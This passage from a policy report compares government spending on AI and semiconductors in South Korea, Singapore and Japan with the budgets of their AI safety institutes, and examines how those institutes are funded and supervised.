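The first two totals are far too broad to count as safety spending, and the amounts for the relevant research are unknown. The third is about four times the ministry's safety and trust budget, but most cybersecurity work protects ordinary networks and has little to do with testing AI models. Adding it to the safety figure would greatly overstate South Korea's spending on AI safety.

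Safety and trust had no separate budget in 2023. In 2024 the ministry spent 36 won on AI performance and infrastructure for every won on safety and trust. The growth rates that 박 gives imply a ratio of about 141 to 1 in 2026, and the 2027 proposal would raise it to 224 to 1. Safety funding has kept growing since 2026, but funding for performance and infrastructure has grown much faster, by 116% in the 2027 proposal, mainly because the government is buying so many processors. The largest purchase alone costs 140 times as much as all the ministry's safety and trust work.

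### The ratios for 2026

The main ratio compares the AI budget for all ministries (9.9 trillion won) with the institute's budget (8.9 billion won), and is about 1,110 to 1. The other rows of the table use narrower kinds of AI spending.

| Spending in 2026 | Trillion won | Billion dollars | Ratio to the institute's budget | Institute as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all ministries | 9.9 | 6.7 | 1,110 to 1 | 0.09% |
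| AI, science ministry | about 5.1 | 3.5 | 570 to 1 | 0.17% |
| AI performance and infrastructure, science ministry | about 2.85 | 1.9 | 320 to 1 | 0.31% |
| AI research, all ministries | 2.3 | 1.6 | 260 to 1 | 0.39% |

The last row best shows how South Korea divides its research effort, because the institute is a research body and much of the 9.9 trillion won goes to processors and AI deployment. However, the research figure comes from the government's proposal. With the 2.4 trillion won implied by Money Today (2026), the ratio would be 270 to 1.

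The two middle rows are calculated from the 2027 growth rates. The ministry measures its overall budget growth from a 2026 figure that includes supplementary money, so the 5.1 trillion won may include some too.

The institute's real cost may be above 8.9 billion won. If ETRI pays the researchers from its own budget, 30 salaries of 150 million won ($102,000) would add 4.5 billion won ($3.1 million). The whole AI budget would then be about 740 times the institute's cost, rather than 1,110 times. Counting all of the science ministry's safety and trust spending lowers the ratio to between 340 and 490, depending on whether that spending already includes the institute. This still excludes any safety spending by other ministries.

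J-AISI and the related robot research received about 0.9% of the AI money in Japan's latest pair of supplementary and initial budgets, ten times the Korean institute's share. Japan's money has to last about fifteen months and may not be repeated, so the long-term difference could be smaller.

The ratio of South Korea's AI spending to its institute's budget is likely to rise in 2027. AI spending across all ministries is due to reach about 16.5 trillion won, and the institute would need about 14.8 billion won ($10 million) to keep its present share. Based on the estimates above, the ratio would be between about 1,400 and 1,900 to 1.

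### Why the ratios leave out chip loans

Chipmakers repay loans with interest, whereas the institute's spending is not repaid. Adding the full 20 trillion won ($13.6 billion) of loans in the 2025 chip package to the AI budget would raise the ratio of that budget to the institute's from 1,110 to 1 to about 3,360 to 1. It would also compare several years of lending with one year of the institute's budget.

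The interest discount is a better measure of what the loans cost. On the full 20 trillion won, the largest discount would save companies 300 billion won ($204 million) a year. Adding this to the AI budget raises the ratio only slightly, to about 1,150 to 1. The cost would be higher if borrowers defaulted, because the state owns the lender.

Leaving out tax credits is harder to justify, since the government never gets that money back. The ratios omit them only because there is no total for their cost. One large chipmaker could save 2 trillion won on 10 trillion won of equipment, which is about 225 times the safety institute's budget. The Korean ratios therefore mainly measure support for AI and shouldn't be compared directly with Japan's ratio of 170 to 1, which includes chip subsidies.

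## Budget records: Singapore's spending on AI and semiconductors

Singapore has announced roughly S$3 billion ($2.2 billion) for AI and chip research since the start of 2024, nearly all of it spread over about five years. The full cost of its support is higher because it also includes tax breaks and grants to chipmakers, and the government rarely publishes those amounts.

Singapore's two largest AI commitments are each worth "over S$1 billion" over five years. The February 2024 commitment pays for computing power, training and help for industry, while the January 2026 commitment pays for public research. The US dollar amounts below are converted at 1.35 Singapore dollars to the US dollar. They would be about 5% higher at the more recent rate that Reuters' *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) uses for the research money.

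### National AI Strategy 2.0 and the 2024 budget

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched National AI Strategy 2.0 on 4 December 2023. It replaced a 2019 strategy and covered the next three to five years, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI)'s *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023). The strategy has ten "enablers", or areas to strengthen, including research, talent, computing power and a trusted environment for AI.

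The main funding followed in February 2024, when Wong's budget speech promised more than S$1 billion ($741 million) over five years for AI computing, talent and industry. The ministry gave some details two weeks later, in MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024):

- up to S$500 million ($370 million) for high-performance computing
- more than S$20 million ($15 million) over three years for scholarships and overseas internships
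- S$7 million ($5 million) for a master's programme to train AI researchers

These items are part of the S$1 billion, according to *Singapore goes full throttle on AI to secure future for workforce* (2024) from the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that attracts foreign investment. The three items total about S$527 million ($390 million), and the ministry did not break down the rest, which is nearly half of the S$1 billion. The ministry also named a trusted environment as one of four priorities for the year, but the measure it announced for that priority was a set of guidelines on personal data, with no budget.

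Companies are spending far more on computing in Singapore than the state is. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion ($17 billion) in its Singapore operations by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion ($5.2 billion) by 2029, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update* (May 2026). Together, these plans are about 60 times the state's funding for computing. They help explain why the government has bought less hardware than South Korea's. Much of Singapore's policy is to make room for private data centres and help local firms use them.

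### Adoption and training in the 2025 and 2026 budgets

The 2025 budget provided up to S$150 million ($111 million) for an Enterprise Compute Initiative. The state pairs eligible companies with large cloud providers, which give them AI tools, computing power and advice, according to EDB's *Budget 2025 more support for Singapore firms to tap AI solutions, financing* (2025). The scheme is separate from the S$500 million for computing, and no source lists it as part of the 2024 package.

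The same budget included a much larger item, a S$3 billion ($2.2 billion) top-up to the National Productivity Fund. EDB's *Singapore Budget 2025 S$3 billion National Productivity Fund boost* (2025) describes its purposes as attracting high-value technology investment, raising productivity and training workers. The fields Wong mentioned include AI and quantum computing. Counting the whole top-up as AI spending would double Singapore's total, but there is no evidence of how much of it goes to AI.

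The 2026 budget has many AI measures but no overall sum. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) lists these forms of help:

- tax deductions worth 400% of a company's AI spending, on up to S$50,000 ($37,000) a year for two years
- grants that cover up to half the cost of approved AI products for small and medium-sized local companies
- tailored support for leading companies that want to rebuild their business around AI
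- AI training for accountants, lawyers and later other professions, through a programme run by IMDA, the agency that both promotes and regulates the digital industry
- six months of free access to premium AI tools for citizens who complete certain courses

The cost of the tax deduction is unpublished but could be large. A company that spends the full S$50,000 can deduct S$200,000 from its taxable profit. At Singapore's 17% corporate tax rate, this saves it S$34,000 a year, S$25,500 ($19,000) more than the ordinary deduction would. If 10,000 profitable companies claimed the maximum, the state would lose an extra S$255 million ($189 million) a year, more than the average annual cost of the whole 2024 package.

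The May update set targets for AI adoption and training, again without giving costs. Over three years, the government wants to help 10,000 companies move from trialling AI to using it in their operations, and to teach 100,000 workers to combine AI with knowledge of their own field. It also wants to retrain 40,000 technology professionals. Some of these programmes may use money from the 2024 package, which runs until about 2029, so any costs the government publishes for them might not be new spending.

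### Public AI research since 2019

Singapore funds public research through five-year national plans called Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE). Most of its AI research money comes from these plans, so it is easy to count the same sum twice, as AI spending and as research spending.

Lee (2026), in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years to boost AI public*, a Straits Times article republished by the state industrial landlord JTC, reports a first tranche of over S$500 million ($370 million) from 2019 to 2023, drawn from the RIE2020 and RIE2025 plans. The ministry announcement *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (MDDI, 2021) gives slightly different figures: S$500 million already committed to "AI-related activities" under RIE2020 and an extra S$180 million ($133 million) under RIE2025.

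The two amounts in the ministry's announcement total S$680 million ($504 million), which also fits the description "over S$500 million". Alternatively, Lee's figure may cover only research, while the ministry also counted other activities. Either way, adding the S$180 million to Lee's figure could count it twice, because Lee's figure already includes RIE2025 money. The first tranche is best treated as S$500–680 million. It is separate from the S$500 million that the 2024 budget set aside for computing.

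The second tranche is over S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030, or about S$200 million ($148 million) a year. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) calls it an additional investment, so the plan is separate from most of the 2024 package, though both help fund talent. For example, a scheme that brings foreign AI professors to work with local researchers began in 2024 and continues under the new plan.

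Neither tranche covers 2024, but in October of that year the government announced S$120 million ($89 million) for AI for Science, which develops AI tools for fields such as medicine and materials. By May 2026 it had selected 19 research teams in five countries. The new research plan includes AI for Science among its aims, so adding the S$120 million to the S$1 billion might count some of it twice. Adding the S$70 million ($52 million) that Reuters reports for SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, might also count money twice, since it may have come from an earlier research plan.

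Government sources differ on which research plan funds the second tranche. The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan* attributes over S$1 billion to RIE2030, while Lee reports that the money comes from both RIE2025 and RIE2030. Lee's account fits the dates better, because RIE2030 began only in April 2026. It also fits the budget better, because RIE2030 appears to allocate about S$1.2 billion ($890 million) to its digital programme, which covers AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. Funding the whole AI plan from that amount would leave less than S$200 million over five years for the other two fields.

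The AI plan is only part of Singapore's AI research. The Council estimates that 7% of the S$28 billion ($20.7 billion) RIE2025 budget, or about S$2 billion ($1.5 billion), went to projects explicitly linked to AI. That is nearly S$400 million ($290 million) a year, twice the annual average of the new AI plan. The estimate includes AI in areas such as health, where researchers are adapting a medical model to local patient data. The 7% is probably closer to an allocation than to actual payments, because the Council describes the money as spent but expects some of these projects to keep using their RIE2025 funding until 2030.

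RIE2030 has a budget of S$37 billion ($27.4 billion), and the Council intends to spread AI more widely through it. If AI projects received 7% of the budget again, they would get about S$2.6 billion ($1.9 billion). This would include most of the S$1 billion plan, so adding the two would count that money twice.

### How the S$1 billion research plan is divided

The plan has three areas, and the government has published no amount for any of them.

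| Area | What the money is for |
|---|---|
| Fundamental research | A few large research centres in public institutions, working on responsible AI, efficient AI, new methods and general-purpose AI |
| Applied research | Engineers and researchers who turn AI methods into systems for industry, health, transport and public agencies |
| Talent | Training from school to university faculty, including scholarships, research posts and visiting professors |

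He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how the government would divide the money among the three areas and what principles it would follow. MDDI (2026) replied in writing on 24 February 2026 that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it could respond to new opportunities and needs. It said that experts and the usual controls on research funding would guide its decisions.

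The share for responsible AI is therefore unknown. Lee describes this field as designing systems that guard against malicious uses, such as producing harmful content. The government has given no sign that it will divide the money equally. If it did so among the three areas, and then among the four priorities within fundamental research, responsible AI would receive about S$83 million ($62 million) over five years, more than the S$50 million grant for Singapore's AI safety institute.

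The minister's emphasis may be a weak clue to Singapore's priorities. Teo (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week Gala*, spent several paragraphs on AI that uses less energy and water. Singapore has little land and already has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres, so efficient AI would directly help its industry grow. Teo mentioned responsible AI mainly as an example of the other fundamental problems that the research centres might study.

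Even a published amount for responsible AI would be only a rough measure of safety spending. A university centre might study fairness or harmful content without testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Some relevant work also falls outside the plan's responsible AI priority, such as RIE2030's programme on AI security, which covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI tools for defending ordinary networks. The Council gives no amount for this programme either.

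### Public research on chips

The clearest figure for chip support is S$800 million ($593 million) for the Semiconductor Flagship under RIE2030, an average of S$160 million ($119 million) a year over five years. Tan See Leng, the minister in charge of energy, science and technology, presented the figure to parliament in March 2026, according to EDB's *Budget 2026 Singapore commits S$800 million to semiconductor research and development* (2026).

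The flagship puts existing public research centres under joint management and adds new programmes. The national translation centres, which the state research agency A*STAR set up, help companies move a new technology from the laboratory to industrial production. Two university centres do earlier research. Their main fields are:

- advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit
- photonics, which uses light to carry or process information
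- gallium nitride and silicon carbide, materials that suit radio and power chips better than ordinary silicon

Companies can use equipment at these centres that they might not be able to afford. MetaOptics, an A*STAR spin-off, used the photonics centre to make very thin lenses on 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size in modern chip factories. It later sold 3D sensors based on the technology and listed its shares in Singapore. The benefit MetaOptics gained from the centre would be hard to value in a subsidy table.

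The 2025 budget set aside another S$1 billion for research infrastructure. According to PwC's *Singapore Budget 2025 Commentary* (2025), this pays for a national factory for making and testing chip prototypes and for renewing biosciences and medical technology facilities. The chip share is unknown. RIE2030 also has S$1 billion for upgrading research infrastructure, which may be the same money. It is safest to count neither sum as chip support and to note that some of this money goes to chips.

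The public research budget is small relative to the industry. Chip manufacturers in Singapore produced S$160.2 billion ($119 billion) of output in 2025 and employed more than 34,000 people, according to the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*. The flagship's average annual budget is about 0.1% of that output. If the state is paying much to keep these factories in Singapore, most of the money must come through other channels.

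### Tax and investment incentives for chipmakers

The government has not published a total for the incentives that chipmakers receive. *Supporting Businesses and Driving Growth* (2024), a finance ministry summary of the 2024 budget, describes a new Refundable Investment Credit but does not give its cost. The credit reduces a company's tax bill, and the state pays any unused amount in cash, so it is more like a grant than an ordinary tax credit, which is worthless to a company that owes no tax.

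The National Productivity Fund may be another source of support. It received S$2 billion ($1.5 billion) in the 2024 budget and S$3 billion in 2025, partly to attract technology investment. Some of the S$5 billion ($3.7 billion) could go to chip companies, but it could equally go to drug makers or training.

Several things probably explain the secrecy. Tax breaks don't count as spending, so a budget can leave them out without looking incomplete. Governments also often negotiate large incentives with individual companies. If Singapore published the terms it gave one chipmaker, the next could demand at least as much, and competing governments would know what they had to beat. Tax authorities also generally keep a company's tax affairs confidential. MDDI's argument that it needs flexibility was about research grants, which suggests that the government is reluctant to publish allocations even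 when it isn't bargaining with a foreign investor.

Japan, however, still attracts investment even though it publishes the maximum subsidy for each large chip factory, including TSMC's. It can disclose these amounts partly because they are budgeted subsidies and not tax incentives.

Undisclosed incentives could easily exceed all the chip support that has been disclosed. Singapore attracted more than S$30 billion ($22 billion) of investment from chip companies in four years. If incentives covered a tenth of that, they would cost S$3 billion, or S$750 million ($556 million) a year, nearly five times the flagship's annual budget. The tenth is an assumption, and the real share could be much lower or higher. Tan linked the investments to Singapore's earlier research spending. The Council also credits infrastructure, skilled workers and companies' wish to spread their supply chains, but neither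 account provides a way to separate the effect of incentives from these other causes.

### The known total

The table leaves out broad funds and sums that may overlap with the amounts shown.

| Period | Purpose | S$ million | Million dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–23 | Public AI research | 500–680 | 370–504 | Committed |
| Five years from 2024 | AI computing, talent and industry | over 1,000 | 741 | Announced |
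| From 2025 | Cloud computing and AI advice for companies | up to 150 | 111 | Announced |
| 2025–30 | Public AI research | over 1,000 | 741 | Committed |
| 2026–30 | Chip research flagship | 800 | 593 | Allocated |

The last four rows add up to about S$2.95 billion ($2.2 billion). For a single year such as fiscal 2026, the two S$1 billion commitments and the chip flagship together average S$560 million ($415 million). About S$400 million ($296 million) of that is for AI, less than a twentieth of South Korea's AI budget for 2026. These annual figures exclude the cloud scheme, whose annual cost is unclear because it has no published end date.

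These averages are a lower bound on what Singapore has committed to industry, because they omit chip incentives, the 2026 tax deduction and AI projects within other research programmes. They could still exceed what it has paid, because the computing money is a maximum and the government may spend less or spend it late. Even so, a ratio based on the known total will tend to overstate Singapore's safety spending relative to its support for industry.

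### Research for many companies, not a national chipmaker

Singapore's chip policy relies on foreign companies that already have customers. Micron of the United States plans to invest about S$40.5 billion ($30 billion) over ten years in memory chips and packaging. America's GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's United Microelectronics also have large factories in Singapore. Across the economy, foreign companies accounted for S$7.2 billion ($5.3 billion) of the S$9.0 billion ($6.7 billion) that businesses spent on research in 2023.

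Singapore's flagship chip programme pays for laboratories and equipment that many companies can share, in specialised fields where the country already has an industry. Japan has instead become part-owner of a new chipmaker, Rapidus. Its planned support for Rapidus is about 31 times the funding for Singapore's programme, but the gap would be smaller if Singapore's undisclosed incentives could be counted.

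Singapore buys shares in young technology companies. RIE2030 adds S$1 billion to a programme that invests alongside private investors or through venture capital funds. Some of the money may go to chip or AI companies, but the programme spreads it across many small investments, so one failure would cost the state little. The larger danger is that a company like Micron or GlobalFoundries might build its next factory elsewhere, which gives the government a reason to keep offering incentives even though it has no chipmaker of its own to rescue.

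## Budget records: Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and AI Verify

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) has no known budget of its own. The Digital Trust Centre, which serves as the institute, runs on an older grant of S$50 million ($37 million), or about S$10 million ($7.4 million) a year. That is 5% of the average yearly funding in Singapore's S$1 billion plan for public AI research. Much of the centre's work is on privacy and digital identity, so the amount spent on AI safety is probably smaller.

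### A grant for trust technology

The S$50 million goes back to July 2021, almost three years before Singapore had a safety institute. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds public research, promised to spend it on "digital trust" over five years, according to The Edge Markets' *Singapore to invest S$50 mil over next five years*. Aw, in *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities*, describes the technologies they had in mind:

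- privacy tools that let companies learn from data without exposing it
- decentralised ways to prove identity
- tests of whether digital technologies are safe and trustworthy

In June 2022 the two funders announced S$50 million for a new national centre, and IMDA chose Nanyang Technological University to set it up, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The grant began on 1 October 2022 and the centre opened a month later. Its director, Lam Kwok Yan, again described the money as S$50 million over five years. The funders, amount and duration match each time, so these descriptions almost certainly refer to the same grant.

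The money comes from the RIE2025 research plan. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists privacy technology and ways to evaluate the trustworthiness of AI among the centre's aims, so testing AI was within its remit before it became a safety institute. But the grant began two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its size was set more than a year earlier, so it was not planned around testing today's models.

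IMDA gave the centre its new role on 22 May 2024. IMDA handles policy and relations with other countries' institutes, while the centre leads the technical work. The S$50 million is the centre's grant, so IMDA probably pays for its own work from its general budget.

### Whether the new role brought new money

There is no sign that the designation brought new funding. More than two years later, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Digital Trust Centre still name only the 2022 grant as the source of the centre's funding. Both could easily advertise a large new grant and have good reason to, but a small top-up could have gone unannounced.

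If the centre spends its grant evenly, it had about S$34 million ($25 million) left when it became the safety institute, to last a little over three years. This is the most that the grant could have given to the institute's work, and only if the centre had dropped everything else. It didn't. The centre still lists four areas of trust technology:

| Area | What the centre studies |
|---|---|
| Trusted analysis | Drawing conclusions from sensitive data while keeping it private |
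| Trusted accreditation | Evaluating digital products and services, including the fairness of AI |
| Trusted compute | Making computation reliable when it is spread over many machines |
| Trusted identity | Verifying digital identities and assets |

Only the second area clearly overlaps with the work of a safety institute. The new role added four more areas: testing and evaluation, safe design and deployment of models, checks on AI-generated content, and governance. The centre does not publish how it divides the grant among the areas, so the number of areas gives little indication of spending.

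The grant pays for the centre to fund research at other universities, help companies turn research into products, run a test environment for data sharing and train researchers. Some of this is hard to classify. One doctoral student on a centre scholarship works on privacy in "Trusted AI", which could count as AI safety or as ordinary privacy research. The centre's featured company partners work mostly in its older fields. The university's joint laboratory with Mastercard works on digital trust and cybersecurity, and its laboratory with Ant International develops privacy technology, including language models that protect private data.

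A quarter to a half of the grant seems a reasonable guess for AI safety since 2024, but it is only a guess.

### When the grant runs out

A five-year grant that began in October 2022 ends on 30 September 2027, less than ten months from now. No replacement is known.

The Digital Trust Centre could get funding by becoming one of the research centres in the S$1 billion plan, or by working for one. The AI security programme under RIE2030 could also fund it. IMDA could pay for the institute directly, which would give the institute a visible budget for the first time. The funders could also extend the old grant if some of it is unspent, but that would add time, not money.

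The choice will affect what the institute can do. Research funding usually goes to projects with academic results, but a safety institute also has to repeat tests whenever companies release new models, work that appeals less to universities. J-AISI faces a similar deadline in March 2027.

### What AI Verify tests

Much of Singapore's public work on AI testing takes place outside the centre, through AI Verify, which consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit. In May 2022, IMDA and the country's data protection commission released an early version for companies to try.

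The framework covers 11 principles, such as transparency, security and human oversight, with criteria and test processes for each. The toolkit runs technical tests of fairness, explainability (whether people can tell why a system gave a result) and robustness (whether the system still works when its input changes). It examines only the system's inputs and outputs. Companies can test their own systems or have an outside tester do so.

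IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* says that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and can't guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. The toolkit was built for older kinds of AI, such as programs that score loan applications, and can't test large language models. IMDA has since updated the framework to cover the risks of generative AI.

The software for testing language models is Project Moonshot, launched in May 2024. It puts standard questions to an application and also supports red teaming. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its core tests look for these problems:

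- false or inaccurate answers
- bias in decisions
- undesirable content
- leaked data
- weakness against prompts designed to get around safeguards

One sample question is whether nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish. It is Malay, so a chatbot that says yes is making an error that a test written abroad might miss. Such questions are cheap to write and useful to a local company, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

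### Who pays for the AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation, which has looked after the tools since June 2023, is a not-for-profit company wholly owned by IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Neither its budget nor its funding from IMDA is known. Because it is a wholly owned subsidiary, its spending is probably included in IMDA's group accounts, combined with much larger spending on other things.

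The Foundation began with seven premier members and more than 60 general members, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). IMDA's *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, its annual report for 2024/25, reports 200 members. The premier members are now IMDA, Amazon's cloud business, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce.

Each premier member of the AI Verify Foundation appoints one person to a governing committee, which advises on strategy and on which tools to develop. Two thirds of the premier members' representatives, currently six of nine, must be present for a vote. The charter leaves members' other rights and duties to separate agreements, and any fees they pay are unpublished.

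Members can also contribute expertise and code, and the Foundation releases the code under an open licence. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek, promised to work on technical audits and independent test laboratories, but it is no longer on the list of premier members. IMDA supplied the original toolkit and has one vote on the committee, like any other premier member. Its control comes from owning the Foundation, since the charter gives members no rights under company law.

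This arrangement lets Singapore use engineers it would otherwise have to hire. But companies that sell AI models also help decide how the public tools for testing them develop. Open code reduces this risk because anyone can inspect the tests or add harder ones, but it doesn't ensure that someone will pay for tests large members would rather avoid.

### Grants for testing

In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation started a pilot with 16 testing firms and 17 developers of generative AI applications. In one case, Changi General Hospital and a consulting firm tested a tool that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports. They used anonymised reports and worked with medical experts to decide how to measure its accuracy. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reported that human experts were essential at every stage of the pilot, from designing tests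 to interpreting results. Testing of this kind therefore still takes a lot of labour, even when the software is free.

Private companies seem to have carried some of that cost. The Foundation's guidance for the permanent scheme that followed in July 2025 mentions testers who had worked without charge. IMDA and the Foundation introduce testers to companies and give advice for free, and they are working towards subsidising part of the testers' fees. The money would go to the company that builds or uses the AI system. One condition would be that the tests are done in Singapore, so the subsidy would support a local testing industry as well as safer products. No amount has been published, so the subsidy can't be added to the ratio.

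The Foundation also accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. It checks their technical ability and finances, among other things. These checks could make it easier for companies to buy tests without a subsidy.

The Digital Trust Centre's calls for research and innovation proposals are funded from its S$50 million, so they add nothing to the total. In June, CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported that IMDA also has a partnership with Microsoft on the safety of the most advanced models. Help from a company can be very valuable to a small institute, for example if it includes early access to models, but it isn't public spending.

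In December 2023 IMDA and two partners launched a S$70 million ($52 million) programme to build language models, according to the 2023/24 edition of IMDA's *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*. That is 40% more than the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant.

### Staff numbers

There are no published staff numbers for the Digital Trust Centre, the Singapore AISI, the AI Verify Foundation or the IMDA officials who work on AI safety policy. The Foundation's charter refers to Foundation staff, so the Foundation isn't run only by volunteers from member companies.

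The centre aims to "nurture" 100 researchers in digital trust, which covers privacy and identity as well as AI. This is a training target that includes doctoral students, many of whom will leave for other jobs, so it is not comparable with the more than 100 technical staff at Britain's institute.

The grant sets a rough limit on the number of staff. The median wage in Singapore's technology jobs was S$7,950 ($5,900) a month in 2024. At that wage, S$10 million would pay about 105 people for a year, with nothing left for computers, overheads or grants to other universities. The centre probably employs far fewer, not counting students, and only some of them work on AI safety.

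### Singapore's ratios

The main ratio is 20 to 1, between the research plan's average of S$200 million a year (S$1 billion over 2025–2030) and the centre's S$10 million a year.

This calculation assumes that both sums are spent evenly and that all the centre's work is AI safety. The table below changes the second assumption. The last two rows also add funding for responsible AI, estimated at S$83 million over five years if the research plan's money is divided equally.

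| What counts as safety spending | S$ million a year | Share of S$200 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre's whole grant | 10 | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| Half the grant | 5 | 2.5% | 40 to 1 |
| A quarter of the grant | 2.5 | 1.25% | 80 to 1 |
| The whole grant and responsible AI | 26.7 | 13% | 7.5 to 1 |
| A quarter of the grant and responsible AI | 19.2 | 10% | 10 to 1 |

The first three rows are the better guide to the institute itself. The last two cover public research on responsible AI more broadly and rely on the assumed equal split, but they show how much the result changes with the definitions used.

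IMDA's own staff costs would raise the figures slightly. Ten officials at S$150,000 ($111,000) each would add S$1.5 million a year and bring the 5% to nearly 6%.

Counting more kinds of industrial support lowers the share. Singapore's known commitments to AI and chip research average S$560 million a year, which is 56 times the centre's whole annual grant and 224 times a quarter of that grant.

The grant and the research plan overlap for less than three years. If the grant ends in September 2027 without a replacement, only about S$25–28 million ($19–21 million) of it will fall within the plan's period. Even if all of that money goes to AI safety, it is less than 3% of the full S$1 billion.

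## Laws and organisation charts: which ministries house the institutes

AI safety and industrial policy overlap most in Japan, where METI runs the chip programme and supervises IPA, which hosts J-AISI. But South Korea's arrangement may be more awkward for testing AI models, because its science ministry (MSIT) oversees the institute's host and also runs the competition through which companies win public help to build national models.

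| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA, a government agency | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Supervisor | METI and the Digital Agency | MSIT | IMDA |
| Main source of money | METI grants to IPA | MSIT | National Research Foundation and IMDA |
| Basis | Prime minister's instruction | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Designation by IMDA |
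| Chip support | METI, partly through IPA | Mainly the industry ministry and a state bank | EDB and A*STAR |

### Who directs J-AISI

J-AISI began with an instruction from Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, in December 2023, and opened two months later. A 2024 government strategy names it as Japan's central institution for AI safety.

Different parts of the government set policy for Japan's AI safety institute (J-AISI), fund it and manage it day to day. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews AI safety policy. According to J-AISI (2026), 12 ministries and agencies take part in the institute, including METI, the agriculture ministry, the police and the defence ministry. Five research and technology bodies, including IPA, also take part. A steering committee under J-AISI's director examines individual projects.

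METI has two kinds of influence that most of the 12 lack. It supervises IPA jointly with the Digital Agency, and it pays the grants that fund J-AISI's projects. The Cabinet Office also has some control over the money, because it received the latest 8.8 billion yen before METI did.

The government's second basic plan for AI, which the Cabinet Office (2026) published in July, gives the Cabinet Office the lead in strengthening J-AISI. METI and the communications ministry have supporting roles. The plan also makes METI responsible for chip production, data centres and Japanese foundation models for robots.

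On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi gave METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, instructions on both AI safety and development. She told him and the minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, to expand J-AISI, then told Akazawa to work with willing companies on a Japanese foundation model for robots, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

### IPA's double role

IPA became J-AISI's host 18 months before it could invest in chipmakers. A May 2026 presentation by IPA lists the duties and changes that came in quick succession:

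- February 2024: the J-AISI secretariat
- April 2025: joint supervision by METI and the Digital Agency
- May 2025: more work on cybersecurity
- August 2025: share purchases and debt guarantees for chips and AI

By June 2026 the government had put 250 billion yen into Rapidus shares through IPA, which hosts J-AISI. This is IPA's largest known investment. Argus Media quoted Akazawa, one of the ministers responsible for IPA, as calling the project "a national undertaking that must succeed". He therefore has a strong political interest in the investment.

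METI lists the money for Rapidus shares as capital for IPA in its chip and AI account, while J-AISI's funding comes to IPA as an operating grant. IPA would find it hard to use one for the other, so the Rapidus investment is unlikely to reduce J-AISI's budget directly.

Rapidus is also a fairly remote source of pressure on test results, because it makes chips and J-AISI evaluates AI systems. A harsh report on a chatbot would do little to the value of IPA's shares in Rapidus unless it reduced demand for AI chips in general. IPA's power to guarantee the debts of companies that install large AI servers poses a more direct problem, because such a company might also sell the AI that J-AISI tests.

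METI also supports AI models through GENIAC, a programme that has helped Japanese developers pay for computing power since February 2024, the month J-AISI opened. A METI presentation from an AI safety symposium, published by AIST (2025), describes subsidies for using Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which cover half the cost for large companies. If J-AISI found one of these models unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its supervising ministry had helped pay for.

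AIST, which does the robot research for J-AISI, has a similar conflict. METI's chip and AI account set aside 31.8 billion yen ($204 million) for AIST's operations in fiscal 2025, more than three times the 8.8 billion yen that AIST shares with J-AISI.

IPA has changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency, Japan to Innovation Platform Agency, Japan, as part of a rebranding that it says is meant to make its role and direction clearer. Its initials and Japanese name are unchanged, and it still has the job of promoting the industry. J-AISI's July overview uses both English names.

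### The plan for a third supervisor

In December 2025 the ruling party's digital policy group proposed that the Cabinet Office become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, and that the Cabinet Office and METI pay the institute regular operating grants. The group argued that J-AISI had more work to do and needed permanent staff and a secure financial base, and did not cite protecting it from METI as a reason.

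The Cabinet Office noted in April 2026 that joint supervision would require a change in the law. There was a precedent, as the Digital Agency had become IPA's second supervisor a year earlier. On 1 July, J-AISI's overview still listed only METI and the Digital Agency, and no later change is known.

A revision of Japan's AI Act, which could affect J-AISI in a different way, is moving faster. The 2025 Act lets the government investigate problems and give companies guidance and advice, but it has no penalties, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) explains. On 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group put forward a draft outline of what the revised law should contain. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) lists five elements:

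- a duty for providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information
- government powers to issue recommendations and orders
- penalties for companies that break the reporting duties or disobey orders
- a larger role for J-AISI

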